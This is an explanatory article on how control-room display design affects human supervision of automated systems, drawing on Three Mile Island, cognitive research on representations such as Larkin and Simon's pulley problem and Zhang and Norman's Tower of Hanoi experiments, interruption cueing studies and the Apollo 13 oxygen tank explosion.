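# How the design of computer displays shapes human oversight of complex automated systems

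## Supervising a process through a computer screen

The people who supervise a complex system, such as a power plant, an aircraft, a patient under anaesthesia or an automated decision system, are usually called operators, and they can step in when something goes wrong. They rarely see the system itself. They see lamps, dials, numbers and graphics, now mostly on computer screens, and their conclusions depend a good deal on how the designer arranged the data. Representation aiding is the practice of designing displays that make the mental work of supervision easier and more reliable. Much of the field's thinking goes back to the partial meltdown of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

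### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

In a reactor of this type, water carries heat away from the nuclear core under such high pressure that it cannot boil. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure up, and a relief valve on top of it opens if the pressure climbs too far. Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps in a separate water circuit stopped. The reactor water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened, as it should. The valve should have closed again thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

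The control panel's indicator light for this valve responded to the electrical command, not to the valve's position. When the power that had opened the valve went off, the light changed as it would have if the valve had closed, and the operators concluded that it had. The staff therefore did not know that the plant was losing coolant, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

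The operators also misjudged how much water was left. The vessel around the core had no water-level instrument, because it was always full in normal operation, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. That level was rising even as the system lost water, so the system appeared too full. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the emergency water injection, which had started automatically, from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Steam then began to form in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressurizer, so its level remained misleading. If the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

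Meanwhile more than a hundred alarms went off. One of the two control room operators, Craig Faust, later said that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel" because it "wasn't giving us any useful information". Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) cite his remark in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a study for the US Air Force, as an early example of a complaint they have come across in many other control centres.

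The panel was only one of several causes. The valve was faulty, the emergency procedures were poor, and nobody had trained the crew for a leak of this kind. But there is some reason to think that another crew might have made similar mistakes. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose there too while the pressure fell, and the operators also interfered with the emergency injection. The plant was running at only 9 percent power and suffered no serious harm. Two incidents are thin evidence, but they fit Woods and Cook's general claim in *Perspectives on Human Error* that researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, but are bad at predicting when or how often they will make one.

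### Supervisory control

The monitored process is the plant, vehicle, patient or other system whose state a display presents. In supervisory control, automation handles the routine control of that process, while a person watches, sets goals and steps in. The engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan wrote about supervisory control in the 1960s, with remote manipulators in mind. If a signal takes seconds to reach a distant robot arm, it makes more sense to give the arm a goal than to steer it.

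The first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident show how automatic systems and operators divide the work. Within two seconds of the pumps stopping, automatic systems had shut down the turbine. Within eight seconds they had dropped the control rods that halt the nuclear reaction, and within fourteen the emergency feedwater pumps were running. High-pressure injection came on at about two minutes. None of this needed a human decision. The crew had to work out what had happened and whether the automatic systems were responding correctly, and their most consequential act was to override one that was. They had the authority to do that for good reason, since automation can also be wrong. But operators need grounds for overriding it, and in a control room those grounds come almost entirely from the displays.

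The process also keeps changing while the operator thinks, unlike most problems solved at a desk. The crew cut back the water injection because they thought the rising level meant there was too much water, and about a minute later the water in the reactor began to boil.

### Workload and situation awareness

To find out whether one display is better than another, researchers usually measure how well people perform with each, and they often measure two other things.

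Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to what the person can give it at that moment. It is therefore not a property of the task alone: a shutdown that an experienced crew handles calmly at noon may swamp a tired one at four in the morning. The most common instrument for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

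- mental demand
- physical demand
- time pressure
- effort
- frustration
- their own performance (where a high number means a poor one)

The person then picks, from each of the fifteen possible pairs of these scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

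Suppose an operator gives mental demand 90 (weight 5), time pressure 80 (4), effort 70 (3), frustration 60 (2), performance 40 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The weighted score is 1,140 / 15 = 76. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 58, because it counts physical demand, which this operator thought irrelevant. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and use the plain average, so scores from different experiments are not always comparable. The questionnaire also relies on memory, and one rating for a whole hour can hide five minutes of very high workload.

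Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley distinguished these three parts, which can fail separately. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who reached the Three Mile Island control room about 45 minutes into the accident, noticed at once that the pressurizer level was very high while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen. But neither he nor the crew yet understood that the readings meant a leak, or foresaw that the core would soon be partly out of the water.

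Low workload does not guarantee good situation awareness. An operator with a simple, wrong explanation may find the job quite easy for a while.

After an accident, "they lost situation awareness" can mean little more than "they turned out to be wrong", so the term needs some care. Woods and Cook review experiments in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated what others could have known beforehand, even after being warned about this bias. Researchers often avoid this problem by measuring awareness before the outcome is known. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks the operators what the main readings were, what is happening and what they expect next.

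### Data that are available and data that inform

A sensor measured the temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, 200°F indicated an open valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data went as high as 285°F. He and his crew dismissed the readings. The pipe usually ran hot because the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for some time, and Zewe thought the rest of the heat was left over from when the valve had opened properly.

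That was a reasonable thought, but he could not check it from the number alone. A pipe below a valve cools down if the valve is closed but not if it is open. A plot of the temperature over time, next to the curve of a pipe that is cooling normally, might have settled the question in a few minutes. The temperature reading was available all along, but no one learned anything from it because the operators would have had to supply that comparison themselves.

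The indicator light failed more completely. Once the command to close had gone out, the light would look the same whether the valve had closed or stuck. Since its appearance was equally likely in both cases, seeing it should have left the odds between them exactly where they were. Yet a designer could have made that light as large, bright and well labelled as anyone liked. Rules about letter height, contrast, colour and reach govern whether an operator can read a display, and a display can satisfy every one of them without helping the operator to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. (Three Mile Island broke some of the simpler rules too. A few important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments ran off the end of their scales.)

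Woods and colleagues call the general pattern the data availability paradox. Technology keeps making more data accessible, and everyone involved agrees that access is good in principle, but people's ability to interpret the data has hardly grown. The researchers say most accident reports include some version of the statement that the necessary data were "physically available" but not "operationally effective".

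Their example of data that did inform someone comes from astronomy. In August 1977 Jerry Ehman was reading a printout from an Ohio State radio telescope used to search for signals from other civilisations. The page had fifty columns, one for each radio channel, and every twelve seconds the computer printed one character per column to show the strength of the signal above the background. It used digits up to 9 and then letters, so A meant 10, B meant 11 and so on. In one column Ehman found the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5, and wrote "Wow!" in the margin.

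The characters 6EQUJ5 mean nothing to someone who doesn't know the code. They stand for the values 6, 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5, a signal that rises and falls as it would if the telescope's beam swept across a fixed source in the sky. Ehman could see this from the characters alone because he knew the code, what he was looking for, and that the printout usually showed low random numbers. If the same six values are plotted as a line, anyone can see the rise and fall.

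The printout and the plot are different representations of the same data. A representation is the way a display maps data about the monitored process onto what the operator sees and hears, and every mapping makes some questions easier to answer than others. Representation aiding means helping people with a task by changing how the problem is presented rather than solving it for them. With the plot, people no longer have to decode the data, but they still have to judge whether the signal is interesting, and someone who knows nothing about telescopes could see the hump and think nothing of it.

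### Presentation, automation and advice

The reactor at Three Mile Island is a useful example for comparing other ways to help an operator. Water's boiling point depends on its pressure. The crew could read the temperature and pressure of the reactor water, but nobody combined the two readings to see that it was about to boil.

An engineer could automate the response, with a lock that keeps the emergency injection running until the water is safely below its boiling point, whatever the operators want. Software could compare the readings and advise the operators of a probable leak. Or the display could plot pressure against temperature with the boiling line drawn in, so that the crew could watch the plant's position drift towards the line and decide for themselves what to do.

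The case for the plot is strongest when something happens that nobody planned for. The boiling line is valid whether the pressure fell because of a broken pipe, a stuck valve or a cause no designer considered. Automation and advice usually depend more on someone having anticipated the event. Before 1979, the regulator's reviews of loss-of-coolant accidents had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and software based on the same assumptions might well have missed a small leak through a valve.

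The plot's drawback is that someone still needs the time and knowledge to read it. No display would have dropped the control rods within eight seconds. Woods and colleagues, who favour better representations, concede that people must develop considerable expertise to read raw data fields like Ehman's printout, and that even experts often miss things. All of these kinds of help are normally useful in a plant, and the automation and advice also need displays.

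Designers tend to choose a kind of display based on what they think the problem is. Woods and colleagues distinguish several diagnoses of data overload. If the problem is clutter, the remedy is to show less. If people have too much to get through in the time, the remedy is to automate some of the work. They put most weight on another diagnosis, that nobody can say in advance which data will matter. They therefore favor displays that show each value with the relations and events that give it meaning. This diagnosis also counts against simply showing less. A designer trying to reduce clutter would probably remove the temperature of a drain pipe, for example, because it seems unimportant in normal operation, but it could matter when something goes wrong.

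### Where the idea came from

The idea that a display can produce errors predates Three Mile Island. In 1947 investigators were blaming crashes of US military aircraft on pilot error, reasoning that the aircraft could fly and the pilots had had the data they needed. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied what pilots actually did in the cockpit. According to Woods and Cook, the two found that pilots misread instruments and grabbed the wrong controls relatively often, especially under pressure, and traced these slips to particular features of the design. In Denmark, from the 1960s onwards, Jens Rasmussen studied how technicians and plant operators reason about faults.

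The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island brought money and urgency. The NRC Special Inquiry Group, one of the bodies that investigated it, drew much of its human factors section from work it had overseen at a contractor, the Essex Corporation. The NRC's TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force put control room reviews and a display of the plant's safety status on its agenda. It also listed disturbance analysis systems, which are software that traces a burst of alarms to a cause, and the division between manual and automatic operation. Presentation, advice and automation were therefore all under discussion from the start.

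Cognitive systems engineering grew out of the control-room studies of those years. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named it in a 1983 paper, and it owes a great deal to Rasmussen. Its main principle is that people and machines should be studied as one system. On this view it makes little sense to ask whether the Three Mile Island crew failed or the panel did, because the crew and the panel together had to recognise a leak. A designer, however, can redraw only the panel. Woods and his colleagues developed representation aiding from these ideas during the 1980s and 1990s.

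Sources disagree about how much this research influenced the people who build control rooms. The NRC credits the accident with sweeping changes, including in human factors engineering, and lists better instruments and controls among the improvements at its plants. But fifteen years after the accident, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) wrote in *Behind Human Error* that the research had had "remarkably little impact" on the industries, engineering groups and regulators they dealt with, most of which still explained accidents with folk theories of human error.

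## Why no display of data is neutral

A display favours some conclusions over others even when it is legible and shows all the data. It passes on the facts from the sensors, but it also influences how the operator interprets them.

Two displays can hold the same information and still differ in how quickly people can find things in it, recognise what they have found and draw conclusions. Whichever display the designer chooses, even without thinking about it, will make some judgements easier and others harder than the alternative would have. Even a column of accurate numbers can make it hard to notice that a tank is slowly draining.

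Most of the argument depends on the claim that the same information can be easier to use in one form than in another, and that claim can be made quite precise.

### Equal information, unequal work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two ways in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if a person could infer everything in each one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, a person can draw the same inferences easily and quickly from both. Larkin and Simon admitted that "easily" and "quickly" are not precise terms. How easy an inference is depends on the procedures the reader has learned as well as on what is on the page.

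The reader's work can be divided into search, recognition and inference. Search means finding the items needed, recognition means noticing that those items fit a rule the reader knows, and inference means applying the rule to derive new information.

One of their worked examples is a pulley problem. A weight of 1 unit hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. A second weight hangs from both pulley C and the right end of the first rope. The ropes and pulleys have no weight or friction, and nothing moves. The problem is to find the second weight.

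Everyone the authors had watched try this reached for a pencil and drew a sketch. With the sketch it is not hard:

1. A frictionless rope has the same tension all along its length, so the first rope pulls with a force of 1 at both ends.
2. Pulley A carries both sides of that rope, 1 + 1 = 2, so the tension in the second rope is 2.
3. The second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, so C lifts 2 + 2 = 4.
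4. The second weight hangs from C and from the end of the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

Larkin and Simon break the solution into seven smaller inferences, which are the same whether the solver uses sentences or a diagram, but the search for information differs. They wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements, such as one saying that the first weight hangs from a particular rope, and modelled a solver who works through the list in order. To confirm that the first weight hangs from only one rope, this solver has to check all 25 statements, because any of them could mention a second rope. Over the seven steps, the solver examines 138 items. In the diagram, a solver looking at a rope can see the pulleys and weights next to it, and never has more than two neighbouring places to try next. A few of those tries fail, but they do so immediately.

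Larkin and Simon's figure of 138 comes from a model with a deliberately simple search rule, and they did not time anyone. A reader might search much less by first sorting the statements by object, but putting everything about pulley C in one place is already part of the work of drawing the diagram.

Their second example, a geometry proof, is mostly about recognition. Two lines cross between two parallel lines, and one of them bisects the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles they form are congruent. The problem statement leaves out the triangles' corners, sides and angles. Their computer program started with 15 items of information and had to add 78 items describing these features, which took 41 steps. The geometric reasoning itself added only 10 items in five steps. A person who draws the figure can see the 78 items with almost no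 effort.

Both examples suggest that control room operators can run into trouble when they have to combine separate readings themselves. Nobody at Three Mile Island combined the temperature and pressure readings, probably because doing so at the right moment was harder than understanding the physics.

### The game of fifteen

A number game shows the same thing without any physics. Two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, and neither can pick a number already taken. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

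Suppose you hold 4 and 8, your opponent holds 3 and 9, and it is your turn. The numbers left are 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Which should you take?

Most people have to work through some sums. If you take 6, then 4 + 6 needs a 5 and 8 + 6 needs a 1. Both numbers are free and your opponent can take only one of them, so you win. (Taking 5 also works, because it leaves you needing either 6 or 2.)

Now put the numbers in a square:

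| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. These eight lines match the only eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15, so they cover every way to win, and the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. You hold the two bottom corners, and your opponent holds the square between them and the middle of the left side. Anyone who has played noughts and crosses will see that taking the top right corner or the centre gives you two open lines at once.

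The list of numbers and the square are informationally equivalent, because a player who knows the rules could reconstruct either from the other. But they are far from computationally equivalent. The square shows 5 at the centre, where it belongs to four of the eight lines, while nothing in the list marks it as special.

To make the winning lines visible, though, the square breaks up the numerical order, which makes some other tasks harder. To find the highest number still free, a player with the ordered list can read 7 off the end of what remains, while a player with the square has to scan all the cells. The square is still much the better display for playing the game, but only because of what the players are trying to do.

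### Rules in the head and rules in the objects

Neither of those examples is an experiment. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, ran a series of them with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a set of disks from one arrangement on three poles to another. In their version the largest piece goes on top, and there are three rules:

1. Move only one piece at a time.
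2. Move a piece only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. Move only the largest piece in a place.

The experimenters made three versions, each with a story about a waitress in an eccentric restaurant. In the first, the pieces were oranges on plates, and the player had to memorise all three rules. In the second, they were doughnuts, represented by plastic rings on poles. Only the top ring on a pole could come off, and rule 2 kept the largest ring on top, so the player did not have to remember rule 3. The third version used stacked cups full of coffee. Placing a smaller cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so the player did not have to remember rule 2 either. All three versions posed the same formal problem, and the shortest solution took seven moves.

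Eighteen students each played all three versions once, in different orders. Before each game, they had to recite the rules from memory twice without a mistake. The experimenters timed each game from the word "start" to the last move and counted moves and errors.

| Version | Rules to memorise | Rules built into the objects | Games in which the smallest piece reached its final place first |
|---|---|---|---|
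| Oranges | 1, 2, 3 | none | 11 of 18 |
| Doughnuts | 1, 2 | 3 | 10 of 18 |
| Coffee | 1 | 2, 3 | 16 of 18 |

Players took longest with the oranges, less time with the doughnuts and least with the coffee cups. The numbers of moves and errors followed the same order. The difference in time between oranges and coffee was statistically reliable (p < .01). The difference between oranges and doughnuts fell short of the usual threshold (p < .1), and the one between doughnuts and coffee could easily have been chance (p > .3). Every error broke a rule that the player had memorised, and none broke a rule built into the objects.

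The objects made those errors difficult or impossible. You can't take a ring from the bottom of a pole, for example, without lifting the ones above it. The times and moves are more informative than the absence of errors, since nothing about the objects forced players to be quick. Zhang and Norman suggest that players could check the built-in rules by eye, which left more of their memory free for planning. They also think the coffee cups hinted at a good strategy, getting the smallest piece into place first to reduce the puzzle to an easier one. The last column of the table fits that explanation for the coffee cups, but it does not help explain why players did better with the doughnuts than with the oranges.

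The players also seem to have learned less about the built-in rules, which they did not have to memorise. Few could state them when the experimenters asked afterwards. This hardly matters in a puzzle, but it might matter to an operator who has to work out what to do after such a constraint has failed.

In a further experiment, the players had to memorise all the rules. The researchers tested 36 students on nine versions in which position, size or colour showed each piece's rank and current state. Players were faster and made fewer errors with position than with size or colour. The researchers had also expected size to show rank better than colour, because people can see that one ball is bigger than another but have to remember that red outranks green. Size did do better, but the difference was not significant. The researchers think this was probably because the order of only three colours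 was too easy to memorise.

This result is a problem for screen designers because a screen has only two dimensions of position. If designers use height to show temperature, they can't also use it to show where the sensor is in the plant. They have to fall back on colour, size or a number for the remaining quantities.

In these experiments, students with no practice worked on short puzzles with three pieces. The results are good evidence that the form of a problem can change how hard it is while its logic stays the same, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be for a trained crew.

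### What the computer medium leaves to the designer

Some older instruments had a physical connection to what they showed. A sight glass is a transparent tube on the side of a tank, and the tank's own liquid fills it to about the same height as the liquid inside. The level in the tube falls when the tank drains, and falls faster when a leak is faster, without a designer having to decide how to show either.

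A bar on a computer screen falls only if someone has programmed it to. The chapter *Impact of the Clumsy Use of Computer Technology* in *Behind Human Error*, the 1994 report by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, describes this as a fundamental property of the medium, which is free from the physical constraints that act on the things it represents. A film preserves many of the relations between objects because the physical world imposes them, but on a computer the designer has to build every such link. The chapter borrows the motto "Every parameter you can control, you must control" from W. Carlos, who wrote it about digitally synthesised music.

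The link between a display and what it represents can be wrong even without a computer. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve light was wired to the command circuit instead of the valve itself. Computers give designers many more of these links to think about. A designer must decide how fast a bar should move, what it should do if the sensor fails, and whether two pumps that share a power supply should appear together or each next to the tank it fills. Although the physical plant determines many of these answers, a programmer can build any answer into the software, including one picked because it was the default.

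The same freedom allows much better displays. No physical instrument would naturally produce the pressure-temperature plot with its boiling line, because the pressure and temperature sensors are in different places. A computer can draw it as easily as any other picture. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues call the freedom a double-edged sword for this reason, and say they are not arguing for giving up advanced computer technology.

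### The Impact Flow Diagram

The Impact Flow Diagram in the same chapter shows how poor use of the medium can lead to an operator's mistake. It starts with the properties of the medium, then moves to those of a particular display, the operator's thinking, and finally the operator's actions.

Suppose a tank's level is falling by a tenth of a percentage point every minute, and a screen shows the level as a number.

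The medium is the first influence on how designers display data. A computer can show a value in any form, but a number is about the easiest to put on a screen. The screen is also small compared with the data behind it, so designers have an incentive to choose compact forms.

The second stage is the resulting display. It reads 72.0 at ten o'clock and 71.0 at ten past. Neither number looks wrong, and nothing on the screen shows that the level has changed. The authors say that displays which rely too heavily on raw digital values seem to inform the observer but obscure changes and events. Other entries at this stage include extra modes, arbitrary sequences of commands, and layouts that force people to view closely related data one piece at a time.

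The third stage is the operator's thinking. To detect the leak, the operator has to remember or write down the earlier reading, and then subtract. This adds to the demands on memory when there may already be plenty to remember. Such designs can also make it harder to decide where to look next, and leave operators overconfident in their understanding of the system.

The last stage is behaviour. The operator notices the leak late or, because everything seems fine, takes the tank's refill pump out of service. The diagram also lists surprises from automation here, and brittle workarounds that operators devise to cope with a poor device.

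According to the paper, whether each stage happens depends on context, and a feature is a flaw only in relation to how people use the device. If the tank were so small that it emptied in twenty seconds, the operator would see the number falling quickly. If a reliable alarm covered slow leaks, the plain number might be adequate.

The diagram summarises research by its authors and others. Its arrows have no numbers, so a designer cannot use it to work out how often a cluttered screen leads to an error, or which of two faults to fix first. It also doesn't show how a good display helps. Its authors also point out that investigators who work backwards from an accident typically find one or more of these problems. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if most computer systems of the period had such features, investigators would have found them behind almost any accident and could have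 found them on almost any uneventful shift. The studies that follow people's thinking as they use a particular device are better support.

### Why a graphic might help, or not

A diagram lets a designer group related information, but the designer may still group the wrong things. Every diagram makes some facts easy to see, but those facts may not be useful. For these reasons, Larkin and Simon did not conclude that designers should simply replace numbers with pictures.

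Scaife and Rogers (1996), in *External cognition*, found that this caution had not spread far. They list the common assumptions that diagrams are better than sentences, three dimensions better than two, colour better than black and white, animation better than still pictures, and virtual reality better than animation. Many experiments had studied these kinds of graphics, but few explained why a graphic had helped. Researchers tended to assume that a picture which resembles its subject will produce a correspondingly good picture in the viewer's head, an assumption Scaife and Rogers call the resemblance fallacy.

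Scaife and Rogers use the example of a set of logic problems that Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people in 1993. Each problem combined several either-or statements, so people had to keep several possibilities in mind. Bauer and Johnson-Laird first tried diagrams with abstract icons for the alternatives, which were little or no help. They then redrew the problem as an electrical circuit with switches and a light, and as a jigsaw in which pieces complete a path. People solved these versions faster and more accurately than versions written as sentences. Scaife and Rogers doubt the original explanation that the diagrams helped people compare the possibilities. They suspect that the pictures and the new instructions gave people a different, simpler task.

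In another example, students predict the path of a ball that rolls out of a curved tube. They often say that the ball will keep curving when they see a still drawing, but they pick the correct path, a straight one, when they choose among several animations. Students who had already seen the animations did no better on the still drawing than students who had seen only the drawing. The animations helped students recognise the right answer but apparently did not teach them much.

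Some displays may seem easier to read partly because people have had more practice with them. Zhang and Norman point out that 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. Some of the difference must come from the notation, because Arabic numerals let people multiply digit by digit, but some presumably comes from years of school. Practice may also account for the advantage of Larkin and Simon's diagrams. Kenneth Koedinger and John Anderson, whom Scaife and Rogers quote, suggested that reading things off a picture might only seem easier because people have done so much more of it.

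The most useful explanation in their review is from Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander, who argue that diagrams help because they are less expressive than sentences. A drawing usually has to show one specific possibility where a sentence could leave several open, so the reader has fewer cases to consider.

If that is right, the same property that makes a diagram easy to read can also make it misleading. A designer can write "commanded closed, position unknown" next to a valve, but if the drawing has symbols only for open and closed, the designer has to pick one, and the operator will see a certainty that the data do not support. A third symbol for "unknown" solves the problem if someone thinks of it in advance.

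The theory has improved since 1996, at least for simple cases. *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays* (Hegarty, 2011) reports that cognitive scientists have had good success characterising how people perform well-defined tasks with relatively simple displays. That success does not cover diagnosing an unfamiliar fault from dozens of screens, because the task is poorly defined and the display is complex.

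### Objections

Designers who show data in a plain table and leave operators to interpret them still affect what the operators can find easily. The rawest data in a plant are mostly voltages from sensors, which hardly anyone wants to show a crew. To turn them into a table, someone has to choose the units, the rounding, how often the values update, their order and which ones share a page. Listing pumps alphabetically makes it quick to find a known pump but slow to find all the pumps on one pipe, and listing them in pipe order has the opposite effect. The problem devices described in *Behind Human Error* mostly met the usual guidelines for making data available, legible and accessible, but still caused trouble.

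The objection is partly right, because a plot often loses information. If a plot covers 200 degrees and is 200 pixels high, nobody can read a change of a quarter of a degree from it, so it is not informationally equivalent to the table. This is a good reason to let operators see the exact values when they need them. But a table can be more complete than a plot without being neutral.

Another objection is that experts can adapt to any display. Jerry Ehman could see a signal in a row of letters and digits, and a strong chess player can see an open file on an ordinary board, where a beginner would have to trace the line of empty squares one by one. Larkin and Simon's own theory predicts this. It treats expertise largely as a stock of learned rules for recognising patterns, and a representation is of little use to anyone who lacks the rules that go with it. Cheng, Raggi and Jamnik (2022), in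 their work on software that selects representations, start from a similar observation that interpretations can vary wildly between novices and experts, and even for the same reader from one task to another.

Training therefore matters a great deal, and it could well shrink some of the differences between displays that experimenters find when they test beginners. But the skill is often tied to the form in which people learned it. Larkin and Simon observe that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle with Russian written in Roman letters. To use a new representation fluently, a person has to learn new recognition rules. Operators get plenty of practice at recognising normal operation but much less at recognising rare faults, which is when they most need the display to be easy to read. The Tower of Hanoi experiments can't settle how much of the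 difference between displays remains after practice. Finding out would require comparing how experienced operators handle unfamiliar faults on different displays.

One display can be better than another even though none is neutral, so the choice between them isn't just a matter of taste. Garcia Garcia and Cheng, who have worked on a system for recommending representations, say that in general no single representation is most effective for every problem and every user. One could still be clearly more effective for a given problem and a given user. *What Constitutes An Effective Representation?* (Cheng, 2016) proposes 19 cognitive criteria for comparing representations. Some concern how easily people can read concepts and draw inferences from a representation, and others concern how easily they can create and change it while solving a problem.

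Such comparisons can also be tested outside the laboratory. In *Representing Complex Problems*, Cheng and Barone complain that research on representations has relied on toy problems and narrow subjects such as number systems. They worked instead with industrial and supermarket bakeries, where a scheduler may have to fit hundreds of products a day through shared mixers and ovens. They designed a diagram of the whole production schedule that the scheduler can edit directly, and compared it with the tables and spreadsheets that bakers already used. Bakers tried it in laboratory tasks, in a training bakery where they had to reschedule production as it ran, and in a working bakery. Cheng and Barone report that the diagram was at least as effective as the conventional methods in all the trials, and usually better. They were testing their own invention, so an independent trial would be stronger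 evidence. But the bakers' familiarity with the old tools favored those tools, and the bakers learned the diagram with minimal training.

A comparison like this depends on the experimenters choosing the right tasks. The central premise of *A Theoretical Framework for Representational Design* is that anyone evaluating an interface has to consider meaning. In a control room, this would include what a reading implies about the plant's state and what the crew should do next. Speed and accuracy at reading values are easier to measure, but they can favour the wrong display. For example, a researcher who tested the game of fifteen by timing people as they found the highest free number would recommend the ordered list.

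## How displays direct attention to events and alarms

Control room operators monitor many things at once, usually while working on something else. Even a display that clearly shows a tank draining doesn't help until someone looks at it, and an operator with no reason to suspect a leak may not look for an hour.

### Deciding whether to stop

An uninformative signal forces people to interrupt their work to decide whether they should have interrupted it. *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference and Attention* (Sarter, 2005) describes this as a paradox, following an argument by Woods. For example, a buzzer that sounds when an operator is halfway through starting a pump might mean that there is a leak, or that a filter needs cleaning by Friday. To find out which, the operator has to leave the pump, find the message and read it.

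Kara Latorella, who studied interruptions on airline flight decks, distinguished several ways of handling one badly. People may miss the signal, or notice it but misjudge its importance and carry on. They may also stop their work for a task that could have waited. It is better to understand the signal and deliberately postpone the new task, or to combine it with the current one. A louder buzzer would mainly reduce missed signals, and it would probably make people stop their work needlessly more often.

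People are much better at noticing where to look when they are not using a screen. Woods and colleagues point out that hearing and peripheral vision pick up changes outside the centre of gaze and guide the eyes towards them. They suggest imagining a walk in goggles that leave only a few degrees of view. The wearer could still look at anything, but would have to work out where to look from memory and reasoning alone.

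In *Behind Human Error*, Woods and colleagues complain that display designers by default leave out any cue that something interesting may be happening on a screen that isn't open. The operator then has to remember that the data exist, suspect that they have changed, and call them up.

### Cues for the corner of the eye

The simplest help a display can give is salience, or how strongly something stands out from its surroundings. A flashing light is salient on a panel of steady lights but not among forty other flashing ones. Salience gets people to look but doesn't help them judge beforehand whether looking is worth the trouble.

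Sarter lists three conditions that Woods proposed for a better signal. Operators should be able to notice it while they keep working, it should carry some information about what has happened and how much it matters, and they should be able to evaluate that information without focusing on it.

In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues to Support Task and Interruption*, Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009) tested signals of this kind on 30 engineering students. The students checked sums on a screen, one every ten seconds. On half of the trials, a cue announced a second job, filling a water tank. In one condition, the cue was an exclamation mark over a small clock icon. In the others, one of three circles above the sums flashed green, or one of three devices in a glove vibrated against a finger. The position of the flash or vibration showed which part of the water system needed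 attention, its pulse speed showed how important the job was, and its length showed how long the job would take.

The students noticed 83.3 percent of the exclamation marks, and 99.2 percent of both the flashing circles and the vibrations. They interpreted position correctly 95.1 percent of the time, importance 88.2 percent and duration 83.1 percent. They got all three right for only 70.7 percent of the cues, because each extra piece of information was another chance to make a mistake. They were told to switch at once to important jobs, and switched to 93.1 percent of them. They were told never to switch to unimportant jobs, and switched to 1.3 percent. For jobs in between, they were told to use their judgement, and switched to 46.9 percent.

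The comparison of detection rates slightly favors the new cues over the icon. The new cues stood farther apart from the rest of the display and were more salient, so the students might have noticed them more often even if they had carried no information. A cue on half of all trials also keeps people more alert than one alarm a week would. Still, the students could judge importance almost nine times in ten while doing arithmetic, which is impressive because a plain buzzer gives no clue to importance.

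An earlier experiment from Sarter's laboratory suggests that such information improves the main task too. Forty-eight people did a simulated air traffic control job while other tasks waited for them. The group that was automatically shown how urgent the waiting tasks were, and whether they were visual, controlled traffic better. However, they still had to look away briefly to read this information on the screen.

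Some of the best peripheral information is auditory. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) draws on more than 130 hours of observation to explain how controllers use voice loops, audio channels shared by people in different places. A controller can work at one console while listening in on what others are dealing with.

To notice an event, an operator needs some sense of what is normal. According to Woods and colleagues, people respond much more to contrasts and departures from what they expect than to absolute levels. Designers can make these departures easier to see by keeping the normal state visible. If a row of bars shows the flow through eight identical pumps, a failing pump appears as a gap in the row. Sometimes the important event is that nothing has changed, as when a tank should be filling but its level stays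 at 40 percent. An alarm set for 20 percent would not sound, but an operator could see the problem if the display drew the expected level next to the actual one.

### Four seconds on Apollo 13

In April 1970, one of Apollo 13's oxygen tanks exploded on the way to the Moon. On the ground, the flight controller responsible for the spacecraft's electrical and environmental systems had a screen that showed the state of the tanks as part of a page of numbers. Fifty-four of the numbers were changing, but only two changed in a way that revealed the explosion.

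*Behind Human Error* gives the pressure in the tank second by second, using figures from a history of the Apollo programme by Charles Murray and Catherine Cox. Times are measured from launch, and pressures are in pounds per square inch.

| Mission time | Pressure in oxygen tank 2 |
|---|---|
| 55 h 54 min 44 s | 996 |
| 55 h 54 min 45 s | 1,008 |
| 55 h 54 min 48 s | 19 |

The reading of 996 was high but still within accepted limits. A controller could have seen the explosion in the numbers only by looking at the right one during those four seconds and remembering its previous value, and no one was looking at it then. After that, the screen showed 19, with no sign that the pressure had peaked and collapsed.

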